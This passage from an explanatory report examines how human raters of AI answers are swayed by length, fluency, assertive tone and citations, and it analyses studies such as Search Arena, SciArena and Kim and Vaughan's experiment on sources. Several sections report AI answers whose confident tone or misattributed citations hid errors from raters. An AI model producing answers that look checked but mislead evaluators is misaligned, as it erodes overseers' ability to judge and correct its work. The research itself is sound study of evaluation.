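A rater can also avoid the reading by pasting the task into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this among Mechanical Turk workers paid $1 to summarize a medical abstract of about 400 words. They trained a classifier on summaries written by people for an older study and summaries written by ChatGPT. It flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-written, or 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold. Keystroke logs supported the result, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

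A follow-up on Prolific in July 2023 gave similar results. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model when the instructions didn't mention language models. In a further test with 720 more workers, a direct request not to use one, combined with an obstacle such as showing the abstract as an image, cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 whose submissions showed the clearest signs of use, such as leftovers from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

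Later measurements vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports signs of language model use in 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 84% of 49 Mechanical Turk workers who took the same five-minute survey. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, cites a company study of 5,200 participants on 10 platforms that detected AI agents in at most 1% of cases outside Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* gives a figure of 16% for Mechanical Turk, apparently from the same study. The numbers differ partly because an agent completes a survey on its own, while many workers may only copy a question into a chatbot and paste back the reply. Prolific also has a commercial interest in a low figure.

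Researchers may not notice when crowd workers submit machine-generated answers. In a survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen machine-generated ones. They mostly relied on signs in the text, such as an AI-like style, and only five had used automated detection tools.

These figures all come from writing tasks and surveys, so they don't show how many raters let a chatbot choose the better answer. That would be harder to detect than chatbot-written text, because a preference label is a single click and leaves no prose to examine. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West point out that workers paid by the task earn more if they finish faster, and a long source would make using a chatbot more tempting. This is a reasonable guess about motive, but neither of their experiments tested it.

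In the follow-up study, the summaries that the classifier flagged kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the others and were more similar to one another. If the same holds for ratings, a chatbot's labels could be more accurate than those of a person who skims. But raters who consulted the same chatbot would tend to share its mistakes, much like raters who skim the same pages. The developer would also unknowingly be paying human raters for AI feedback.

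## What do preferences follow when the source goes unread?

A rater who has read little of the source has to judge mostly by the answers themselves. The rater can easily see that one answer is longer, smoother or more confident, or that it has more citations. These signs would be a reasonable guide if better answers also tended to look better. Researchers have tested how much raters rely on them by hiding the source, and by changing how an answer looks without improving its content.

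### Summaries scored with and without the article

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, collected summaries of 100 news articles from each of 12 summarization systems. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test scored the summaries from 1 to 5 in two separate tasks. In one, they saw only the summaries and scored them by preference. In the other, they also had the article and judged whether each summary covered the article's important information. Every summary got three scores in each task.

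The researchers averaged the scores that each of the 12 systems received with and without the article. Systems that did well without the article also tended to do well with it, and the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.926. Systems that wrote longer summaries also tended to score higher, with a correlation between length and average score of 0.833 without the article and 0.875 with it. The systems' average summary lengths ranged from 56 to 78 words, a gap of about one sentence.

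A second round of ratings covered two of the 12 systems, BART and BRIO, along with two general-purpose models and the articles' human-written reference summaries. To measure content separately, the researchers split each reference summary into single facts and had workers check which ones a system's summary contained.

| Summary writer | Score without article | Score with article | Share of reference facts | Average words |
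|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 43% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 30% | 61.6 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | 54.9 |

The order is the same in both tasks. GPT-3 came first although its summaries contained the fewest facts from the reference summaries. Length can't explain its lead over BART, whose summaries were just as long. GPT-3's low share of reference facts isn't necessarily a fault, because BART and BRIO had been trained on summaries like the reference ones and GPT-3 had not. Stiennon and colleagues also found that raters often had good reasons to dislike reference summaries of news.

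Liu and colleagues also looked at four raters who had scored around 20 examples. A rater's scores with the article correlated more strongly with the same rater's scores without it (0.404) than with the average scores other raters gave with it (0.188). The researchers warn that raters' general tastes may have influenced judgments that were supposed to rest on the article.

### How much twelve systems can show

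By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.926 from 12 systems has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.98. The interval for the 0.875 correlation with length is about 0.60 to 0.96. Both correlations are probably real, but the rise from 0.833 to 0.875 is too small to support any conclusion.

Raters who were given the article judged coverage, and longer summaries tended to cover more. Across the 12 systems, the correlation between average length and the share of reference facts, calculated from the published scores, is 0.76. A rater could therefore have favored longer summaries even after reading every article closely. Liu and colleagues report almost no correlation (-0.093) between the scores raters gave with the article and reference facts, but for that comparison they first marked down summaries longer than the reference, which removed much of the credit for covering more.

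Length also doesn't fully explain why the two tasks gave such similar results. A partial correlation removes its linear effect:

$$\frac{0.926 - 0.833 \times 0.875}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.833^2)(1 - 0.875^2)}} \approx 0.74$$

The remaining similarity could come from other surface features, such as fluency. It could also come from real quality that raters can judge without reading the article, such as whether a summary is coherent.

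Averages can also hide the effect of careful reading. Suppose raters with the article caught a serious error in one of every ten summaries from each system. All 12 averages would drop by about the same amount, and the correlation would hardly change. But each preference label compares a single pair of summaries, so those errors would still matter for training.

The four-rater comparison does deal with single summaries, but its result has other explanations too. A rater who likes plain sentences will reward them whether they have read the article carefully or never seen it. Other raters' scores were also a noisy standard for comparison. Raters agreed with each other less when they had the article (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22) than when they didn't (0.35).

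An experiment could separate these explanations by planting errors that only the source reveals. For the housing report, one version of answer B would contain the invented warning from the director, and another would have a true statement of the same length and style in its place. Each rater would score one version, chosen at random, either with or without the report. If *S* is the average score in each group, the effect of having the source is

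$$(S_{\text{true, with}} - S_{\text{false, with}}) - (S_{\text{true, without}} - S_{\text{false, without}}).$$

This value is about zero if raters do not use the report and positive if they do, regardless of how closely the two sets of scores correlate. Using different people in each group would rule out personal taste and memory as explanations.

Such an experiment should also vary the length of the source. Liu and colleagues' raters scored all the summaries of an article in one task, so a few minutes of reading was enough for the whole set. A rater comparing just two answers about a 7,500-word report has far more reason to skip the source and may rely more on the answers' appearance, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from a study of news articles.

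### Length and padding

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested how raters weigh length against accuracy. Wu and Aji had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, varying the length and adding deliberate factual or language errors, then edited the answers by hand where needed. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The raters were 377 Mechanical Turk workers and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts.

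The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which has the same mathematical form as the Bradley-Terry model. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The table shows the first answer's expected share of wins based on these ratings, counting a tie as half a win.

| First answer against second answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words, against correct, 50 words | 67% | 68% |
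| Correct against several major factual errors, both 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Correct against grammatical errors, both 100 words | 61% | 58% |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words, against correct, 50 words | 58% | 31% |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered crowd workers' preference for it more than adding about three major errors did. They preferred a long answer with many mistakes to a short correct one, while the experts usually chose the correct one. The experts' figures are less certain because they come from only 200 comparisons. The task also gave raters no source document, so it shows what they do when they could look facts up but don't have to.

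Both groups liked longer correct answers, and they may have been right to. A 100-word answer can hold advice that a 50-word answer has no room for, and Wu and Aji note that level of detail was one of the criteria. In a simple model, the difference between two answers' scores is

$$\Delta\text{score} = a \, \Delta\text{content} + b \, \Delta\text{length},$$

where *a* is the reward for useful content and *b* is the length bias. When longer answers also contain more, the two terms rise together and a researcher can't tell them apart. Padding an answer with words that add nothing makes the content term zero, so any remaining difference comes from length.

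Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and reported it in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They chose one review for each of 10 submitted papers and lengthened it by hand, repeating its summary in other sections, spelling out its multiple-choice ratings in sentences, and copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and senior reviewers, all with relevant expertise, to judge either the original or the padded version of one review. Everyone also received the paper.

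The padded reviews scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale, and the originals scored 3.73. If one picks a random score for each version of the same review, the padded version scores higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if length made no difference. Padding had the largest effect on coverage, raising that rating by 0.83 points on a separate five-point scale although the review covered nothing new. Ratings of how well the review supported its claims rose by 0.31 points.

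Copying in the abstract may have helped evaluators who didn't know the paper to follow the review. But a review that repeats itself arguably deserves a lower score, in which case the measured bias would understate the true bias. Each evaluator also saw only one version. Someone comparing the two side by side, as in preference labeling, might notice the repetition and score it lower.

This is the only experiment on length, fluency or confidence discussed here in which every rater had a long document to check against. But raters didn't need the paper to notice the padding, because the repetition was visible in the review itself. The trial shows that experienced readers can mistake length for coverage, but not how often they would miss a false statement about the paper.

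Length can also indicate quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which journal articles that had received longer reviews were later cited more often. Perhaps careful reviewers write more. If so, a rater who can't check the source would do better by favoring length than by guessing, at least until writers learn to pad their answers for better ratings.

### Fluency

In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowd workers penalized grammatical mistakes about as much as several major factual errors, while experts penalized the factual errors far more. When crowd workers judged accuracy alone, they gave nearly the same rating to short answers with major errors (955) and short correct answers (963). They therefore either missed the errors or didn't look for them, so a taste for detail or good grammar can't fully explain their overall choices.

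Programmers are a useful comparison because they can check an answer by running it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human-written answers from the question site Stack Overflow. In a larger sample of 517 questions, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors and 77% were wordier than the human ones. The study used ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, so the error rate is weak evidence about current models.

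The programmers failed to recognize 39% of the wrong answers as wrong, even though each programmer tested code from at least one answer. Asked why they had missed the errors, seven programmers mentioned clear, thorough explanations that made the answers seem right. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors.

Still, the programmers preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them more correct, more concise and more useful. They preferred ChatGPT's answers the other 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. So the programmers didn't always prefer the more polished and thorough answer. The study can't isolate the effect of polish or thoroughness, because the answers differed in author, length, tone and accuracy, and 56 pairs are too few to separate these effects.

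### Confidence

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to change the tone of models' answers, asking for either a response "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or an authoritative and persuasive one. The models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowd workers marked errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully marked a smaller set themselves for comparison.

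The table gives the share of answers with each kind of error, excluding answers where the model refused the task. An answer is unfaithful if it misstates something in the request, which for the summaries included the article, and false if it is factually wrong, whatever the request said.

| Tone | Unfaithful, according to workers | Unfaithful, according to researchers | False, according to workers | False, according to researchers |
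|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, workers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. Workers reported unfaithfulness a little over half as often as the researchers did for cautious answers, but about one-seventh as often for assertive ones. These are totals, so they don't show whether both groups flagged the same answers or give a false acceptance rate.

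The researchers' finding that assertive answers had more errors than cautious ones is shaky. It comes from roughly 60 answers per tone, so one answer more or less changes a percentage by nearly two points, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer statements to get wrong. The drop in workers' reports is based on far more answers. That drop would be harmless if the assertive answers had really been more accurate, but the researchers found no sign of that in their own check.

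More assertive answers also got higher overall quality scores from a separate group of workers, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores because, as Hosking and colleagues point out, raters may find good answers more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score much more than being false or unfaithful did. Longer answers also scored better, until they began to repeat themselves.

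A poor first impression can also affect error ratings. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to call it factually wrong, even though the mismatch did not affect whether its facts were true. The researchers suspect that people form an overall opinion first and then let it influence how they judge the details. Buchanan and Loizides observed something similar in people judging whether documents were relevant.

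### Raters who had the text in front of them

Data from raters with short sources suggest that content can matter more than length. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed human choices between Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries and between Nakano and colleagues' WebGPT answers. For each feature, they counted how often people chose the text with more of it, subtracted how often people chose the text with less, and divided by the number of pairs.

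For the Reddit summaries, people's choices aligned best with whether the summary had the same intent as the post. This feature scored 0.596, meaning people chose the better match in about 80% of the pairs that differed on it. Matching the post's level of formality came next at 0.594. Length mattered much more for the models. When Oh and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write summaries deserving scores from 1 to 5, length scored 0.978, so summaries meant to score higher were almost always longer.

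Stiennon and colleagues' raters had read the whole post, which may be why content influenced their preferences most, though length also had an effect. GPT-4o also judged features such as intent, and its judgments may not match what the raters noticed.

### Rankings that adjust for style

Public comparison sites collect far more votes than experiments do. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by their scores. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group behind the site, added terms to the Bradley-Terry model for answer length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. This works like the length correction for the Reddit summaries, but with four features instead of one.

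Length predicted votes far more strongly than formatting did, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Each feature was measured as the difference between the two answers, divided by their total and put on a common scale. If that scale is the standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

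That is a modest effect on any one vote, but the models' scores were close and some models consistently wrote long answers. With the correction, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, built from comparisons users made during their ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work, but notes that an unmeasured difference between the answers could also explain the pattern.

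The same doubt applies to length. LMSYS acknowledges that an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better, in which case the correction removes credit the model earned. Ordinary votes can't show how much of the length effect is bias, because nobody has padded the answers at random. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Arena says that analysis has the same limitation.

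Models that judge answers can also be biased toward longer ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a correction that estimates which answer a machine judge would prefer if both were equally long. The correction raised the correlation between the judge's rankings and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the uncorrected judge rewarded length more than Chatbot Arena's human voters did.

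Most of these votes concern everyday questions with no long source, so the style effects may not be the same size for answers based on long documents. When Arena introduced a ranking for models that search the web, its staff noticed that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they made the ranking without style correction the default in August 2025 while they studied the difference.

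In March 2026, Arena added a ranking based on users' questions about PDF files they upload, a task much closer to that of a rater with a long source. Two months later, Arena reported two further biases in votes from battles it had inserted into one-on-one chats. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena now corrects for both biases, including in the document ranking.

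Some people who upload a PDF know it well, while others upload it to avoid reading it. A vote doesn't show which group the voter belongs to. If Arena asked voters whether they had read the document, it could check whether answer length sways those who hadn't more than those who had.

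## Do citations help raters check an answer, or only make it look checked?

A citation shows a rater who hasn't read the source where to check a claim. If answer B had a link after its claim about the director's warning, the rater could open that page instead of searching the whole report. This helps only if the rater opens the link, the page shows whether the claim is true, and the rater judges the answer accordingly. Otherwise, the link may make the claim look better supported than it is.

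### How often people open citations

Most people who see a citation online don't open it. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults let an app track their browsing for a month. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary with links to its sources. People clicked one of those links in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, and in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

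The 1% figure is approximate. Pew's researchers repeated each search a few weeks later and collected at most three of the cited links, so they would have missed clicks on any others. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, add that a phone may not display any sources until the user taps "Show more". They reanalyzed the same data and found that people clicked on fewer results when a summary appeared, even after accounting for the query's length and wording. But the summaries weren't assigned at random, so the data can't show that they caused the difference.

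Wikipedia readers open references even less often. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged four weeks of reading on the English site in 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views, and 93% of the cited links got no clicks. Clicks were more common on short and low-quality articles, which suggests that readers often open references to find information the article lacks, not to check what it says. On desktop computers, readers held the mouse over a footnote number to see the source more often than they clicked. The researchers left out Wikipedia's editors, who may well check references more often.

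Someone looking up a fact for their own use may have little reason to check it, but two experiments recorded what people do when a researcher asks them to judge an AI's answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked participants how much they trusted a chatbot. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had participants answer factual questions with an AI's help.

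| People | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google users who saw an AI summary (Pew Research Center) | Clicking on a cited link | 1% of visits |
| Wikipedia readers (Piccardi and colleagues) | Clicking on a reference | 0.29% of page views |
| Participants rating their trust (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation number | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Participants answering questions (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | Clicking on a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |

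People differed widely in how often they checked. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. In the other experiment, moving the mouse over a citation only displayed its web address, so even the 9.8% may not have read anything on the cited page. Participants who saw five citations per answer were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101) than those who saw one (24 of 96). They may have been more interested in checking, but the mouse is also more likely to cross a row of five citation numbers by accident.

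Opening every citation would take a long time. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), researchers put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. The responses with citations had nine on average, so a rater comparing two would have 18 to check. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people who opened at least one source spent about a minute longer on a question than people who opened none. At one minute per citation, the rater would need 18 minutes, nearly twice as long as the full WebGPT procedure, in which raters had the relevant excerpts in front of them.

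### Whether the cited page supports the claim

An auditor can measure the share of an answer's citations that support their statements, or the share of its statements that are supported by a citation. Suppose an answer makes four statements and cites a page for three of them, and two of those pages support the statements they're cited for. Two-thirds of the citations are good, but only half of the statements have support. A rater who opens every cited page will find the bad citation but must also notice the statement that has no citation.

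In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues had people evaluate popular AI search engines. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues report that the evaluation found frequent unsupported statements and inaccurate sources. They also mention a medical case study in which ChatGPT cited sources that didn't exist. These findings concern early systems and don't show how often current ones make such errors.

Newer models have still misreported what they cite. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 disappointing answers to research questions, drawn from comparisons in which users rejected both answers or voted against one of the strongest models. One of the five most common problems was that an answer conflicted with a paper it cited, because the model had misread the paper or made a claim the paper didn't support. Because the sample included only failures, it doesn't give an overall error rate.

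A wrong answer can also cite good sources. To prepare their experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked the search engine Perplexity AI to explain why certain answers were correct, including some that were wrong. They found that the pages it cited were all real and relevant to the question, and tended to be accurate. A rater who recognized a reputable web address and looked no further could therefore accept a claim that the page contradicts.

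### What votes on Search Arena reveal

Low click rates suggest that citations may influence people who never open them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in about 12,000 votes on AI models that search the web. They collected the votes over seven weeks in 2025 on a section of Chatbot Arena.

The researchers first found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations. They then sorted the citations in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. With these three counts added, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

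$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + b_S d_S + b_I d_I + b_C d_C)}}.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are scores for the two models. The values $d_S$, $d_I$ and $d_C$ are the differences, on a common scale, between the two answers' numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations. Each coefficient *b* measures how strongly the corresponding difference predicts the vote when the other terms stay the same.

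The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. If the common scale is in standard deviations, an answer with one standard deviation more supporting or irrelevant citations would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

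The similar coefficients don't quite show that one irrelevant citation has as much effect as one supporting citation. If one standard deviation were four supporting citations but only two irrelevant ones, equal coefficients would mean that each irrelevant citation had about twice the effect of a supporting one. Contradicting citations showed no effect, but this is also hard to interpret, because an effect is difficult to detect if such citations are rare.

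An AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the labels. It split each answer into pairs of a claim and a cited web address, then compared each claim with the page's text. Human experts checked some of its labels. Using a model made sense because the 780 conversations for which the team retrieved pages involved more than 20,000 documents, or over 25 per conversation.

However, the model was instructed to choose "irrelevant" if the claim was "completely irrelevant" to the page. This leaves no obvious label for a page that is on topic but doesn't establish the claim, such as a housing report that never mentions the director's warning. Among the citations labeled irrelevant, the researchers found some on loosely related subjects and some where the answer's inference departed slightly from the page. A user might reasonably find such a page useful.

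Answers with more citations may also win because of something else users like. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and users tended to prefer longer answers (coefficient 0.334). Models that use more search results also tend to cite more. One version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro model had an average win rate of 63.9%, compared with 57.6% for a version that used fewer search results. The version that used more results may have won more often because its answers drew on better research, whether or not anyone noticed the citations. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational.

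### Why researchers voted differently

SciArena works similarly but focuses on scientific literature. Zhao and colleagues collected more than 20,000 votes. The first voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. On this site, irrelevant or contradicting citations counted against an answer.

| Feature | Coefficient on Search Arena | Coefficient on SciArena |
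|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, combined with contradicting citations |
| More contradicting citations | Not significant | Combined with irrelevant citations |

Expertise could explain much of the difference. A researcher who sees a familiar paper cited for the wrong finding can object without opening it. Visitors to Search Arena often ask about things they don't know, so they are less likely to spot a misplaced citation. The researchers' training may also have made them pay more attention to citations.

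The sites also gave models different tasks. On SciArena, both models received the same set of up to 30 passages from papers, and software removed most formatting from their answers. On Search Arena, the models used different search systems, so an answer with more citations might also have drawn on better information.

The statistical models differ too. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category. If researchers disliked contradicting citations and didn't care about irrelevant ones, the combined coefficient could still be negative. The labels also came from a different AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which may have separated supporting from irrelevant citations differently. These papers don't apply the same analysis to both groups' votes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

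Whether citations appear to help or hurt an answer in SciArena's votes depends on the statistical model. Zhao and colleagues found a slight advantage for answers with more citations, but Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found that such answers tended to get fewer votes. They analyzed 12,249 of the comparisons with a mixed-effects model, which estimates an overall effect while letting it vary between subjects, types of question and pairs of AI models. They also controlled for the answers' length and how much unique content each contained.

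Specifically, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in the diversity of citations raised it by 1.8 points. Hou and colleagues measure diversity by entropy:

$$D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites one paper six times has a diversity of zero. An answer that cites six papers once each has a diversity of about 2.6, and so does an answer that cites the same six papers three times each. The second of those answers has 18 citations instead of six but no greater variety. The negative effect of citation count is therefore largely about repetition, and it doesn't mean that researchers prefer answers based on fewer papers.

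Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from another collection, ResearchQA, judged by people with or pursuing doctorates. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and citation count lowered it by 6.5. Mismatched references, where a citation number in the text had no entry in the reference list or the reverse, lowered it by 10.1 points. Raters can see a mismatch without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that they checked whether the cited papers supported the claims. Raters in both collections could have opened the papers, but the votes don't show whether they did.

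AI judges also respond to how citations look. Hou and colleagues gave four of them the ResearchQA answers without the cited papers, and altered one answer's reference list but not its text. Changing the publication years or scrambling the words in titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that the links led to the wrong papers, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges couldn't open the links, so they had little chance of noticing the swap.

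### Does a random citation raise trust?

To learn how citations affect people's judgments, researchers have to add or remove them at random. Ding and colleagues did this with 303 people recruited through Prolific. Participants asked a chatbot 10 questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were up to three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some groups saw citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others saw citations to pages from earlier participants' questions.

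Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that also accounted for participants' backgrounds, having citations raised trust by 0.394 points, while having random ones lowered it by 0.268.

The evidence for that last claim is weak. Together, the two coefficients put trust in answers with random citations only 0.126 points above trust in answers with none. Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.09, so a net gain this small could easily be due to chance. The regression also treats 10 ratings from one person as if they came from 10 different people, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The experiment gives better evidence that citations in general raise trust.

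OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote each answer before software looked for related pages, so even the relevant citations were not the basis for the answers. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so higher trust could have been justified for some answers and misplaced for others.

Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. But they chose when to check, and someone who already doubted an answer would have had more reason to look at its citations, so we can't conclude that checking exposed bad citations and reduced trust. Ding and colleagues expected checking to go with lower trust, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

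People's ratings of the chatbot's next few answers did not change significantly after they found an unrelated web address, which counts against a lasting effect of checking on trust. Checking could still have lowered trust in the answer being checked. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some participants to open the citations. If the content of the citations matters, required checking should lower trust more when the citations are random than when they are relevant.

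### When sources expose a wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers, which is closer to a rater's task than reporting trust. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once.

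In the table, a participant "accepted" an answer if they gave the same answer as Theta. In cells with two figures, the first is for right answers and the second is for wrong ones.

| Theta's response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Opened a source | Confidence (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | – | 4.55 / 4.92 | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | – | 5.26 / 5.47 | 1.08 / 1.05 |
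| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 28.2% / 27.9% | 5.50 / 5.43 | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.0% / 22.1% | 5.83 / 5.61 | 1.30 / 1.44 |

Participants accepted 78.2% of wrong answers shown without sources, but 68.2% of those shown with them. Because the researchers assigned the sources at random, this is good evidence that the sources caused the drop. Acceptance of right answers rose by about six percentage points, so the sources didn't simply make participants more suspicious of every answer. Overall accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, rose from 44.5% to 52.6%.

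Explanations, however, made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers with both sources and an explanation 76.9% of the time, almost as often as wrong answers with neither. Raters judging answers about long documents usually see something closer to this combination, since AI systems tend to explain their answers at length.

The false acceptance rates are high partly because the questions were chosen to be hard. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people answered each one correctly without help. When participants saw no sources or explanations, they accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones, apparently because the wrong ones sounded more plausible. Raters would probably do better with ordinary questions, but the comparison between conditions still holds for this set.

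Opening a source helped less than one might expect. Across all wrong answers with sources, participants opened at least one in 25% of cases. They then accepted the wrong answer 63.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% when they opened none. The overall rate is the weighted average of the two:

$$0.25 \times 63.0\% + 0.75 \times 75.8\% \approx 72.6\%.$$

Without sources, people accepted 80.5% of wrong answers. If everyone had opened a source and accepted wrong answers at the 63.0% rate of those who chose to, most wrong answers would still have passed. But this assumes that the people who chose to open a source were no more careful or skeptical than the others, and they may well have been.

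Participants' comments suggest that they used sources both as evidence and as a sign of quality. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with its sources, while 29 wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. Some of that confidence was justified, because some of these people had read a source and overruled Theta.

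People could spot some errors without any source. One of Theta's explanations claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

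The benefit of sources probably depends on their quality. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used real pages that tended to be accurate, and they warn that irrelevant sources or broken links might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it. Their questions were about single facts, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain more water. A link to a 7,500-word housing report would give the rater far more to search.

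## What does legal document review show about reading at scale?

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents that bear on the case when the other side requests them. Lawyers call this process discovery, and a document that falls under the request is "responsive". Government investigators make similar requests. To answer one from the Department of Justice when the phone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million documents, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document, according to *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010).

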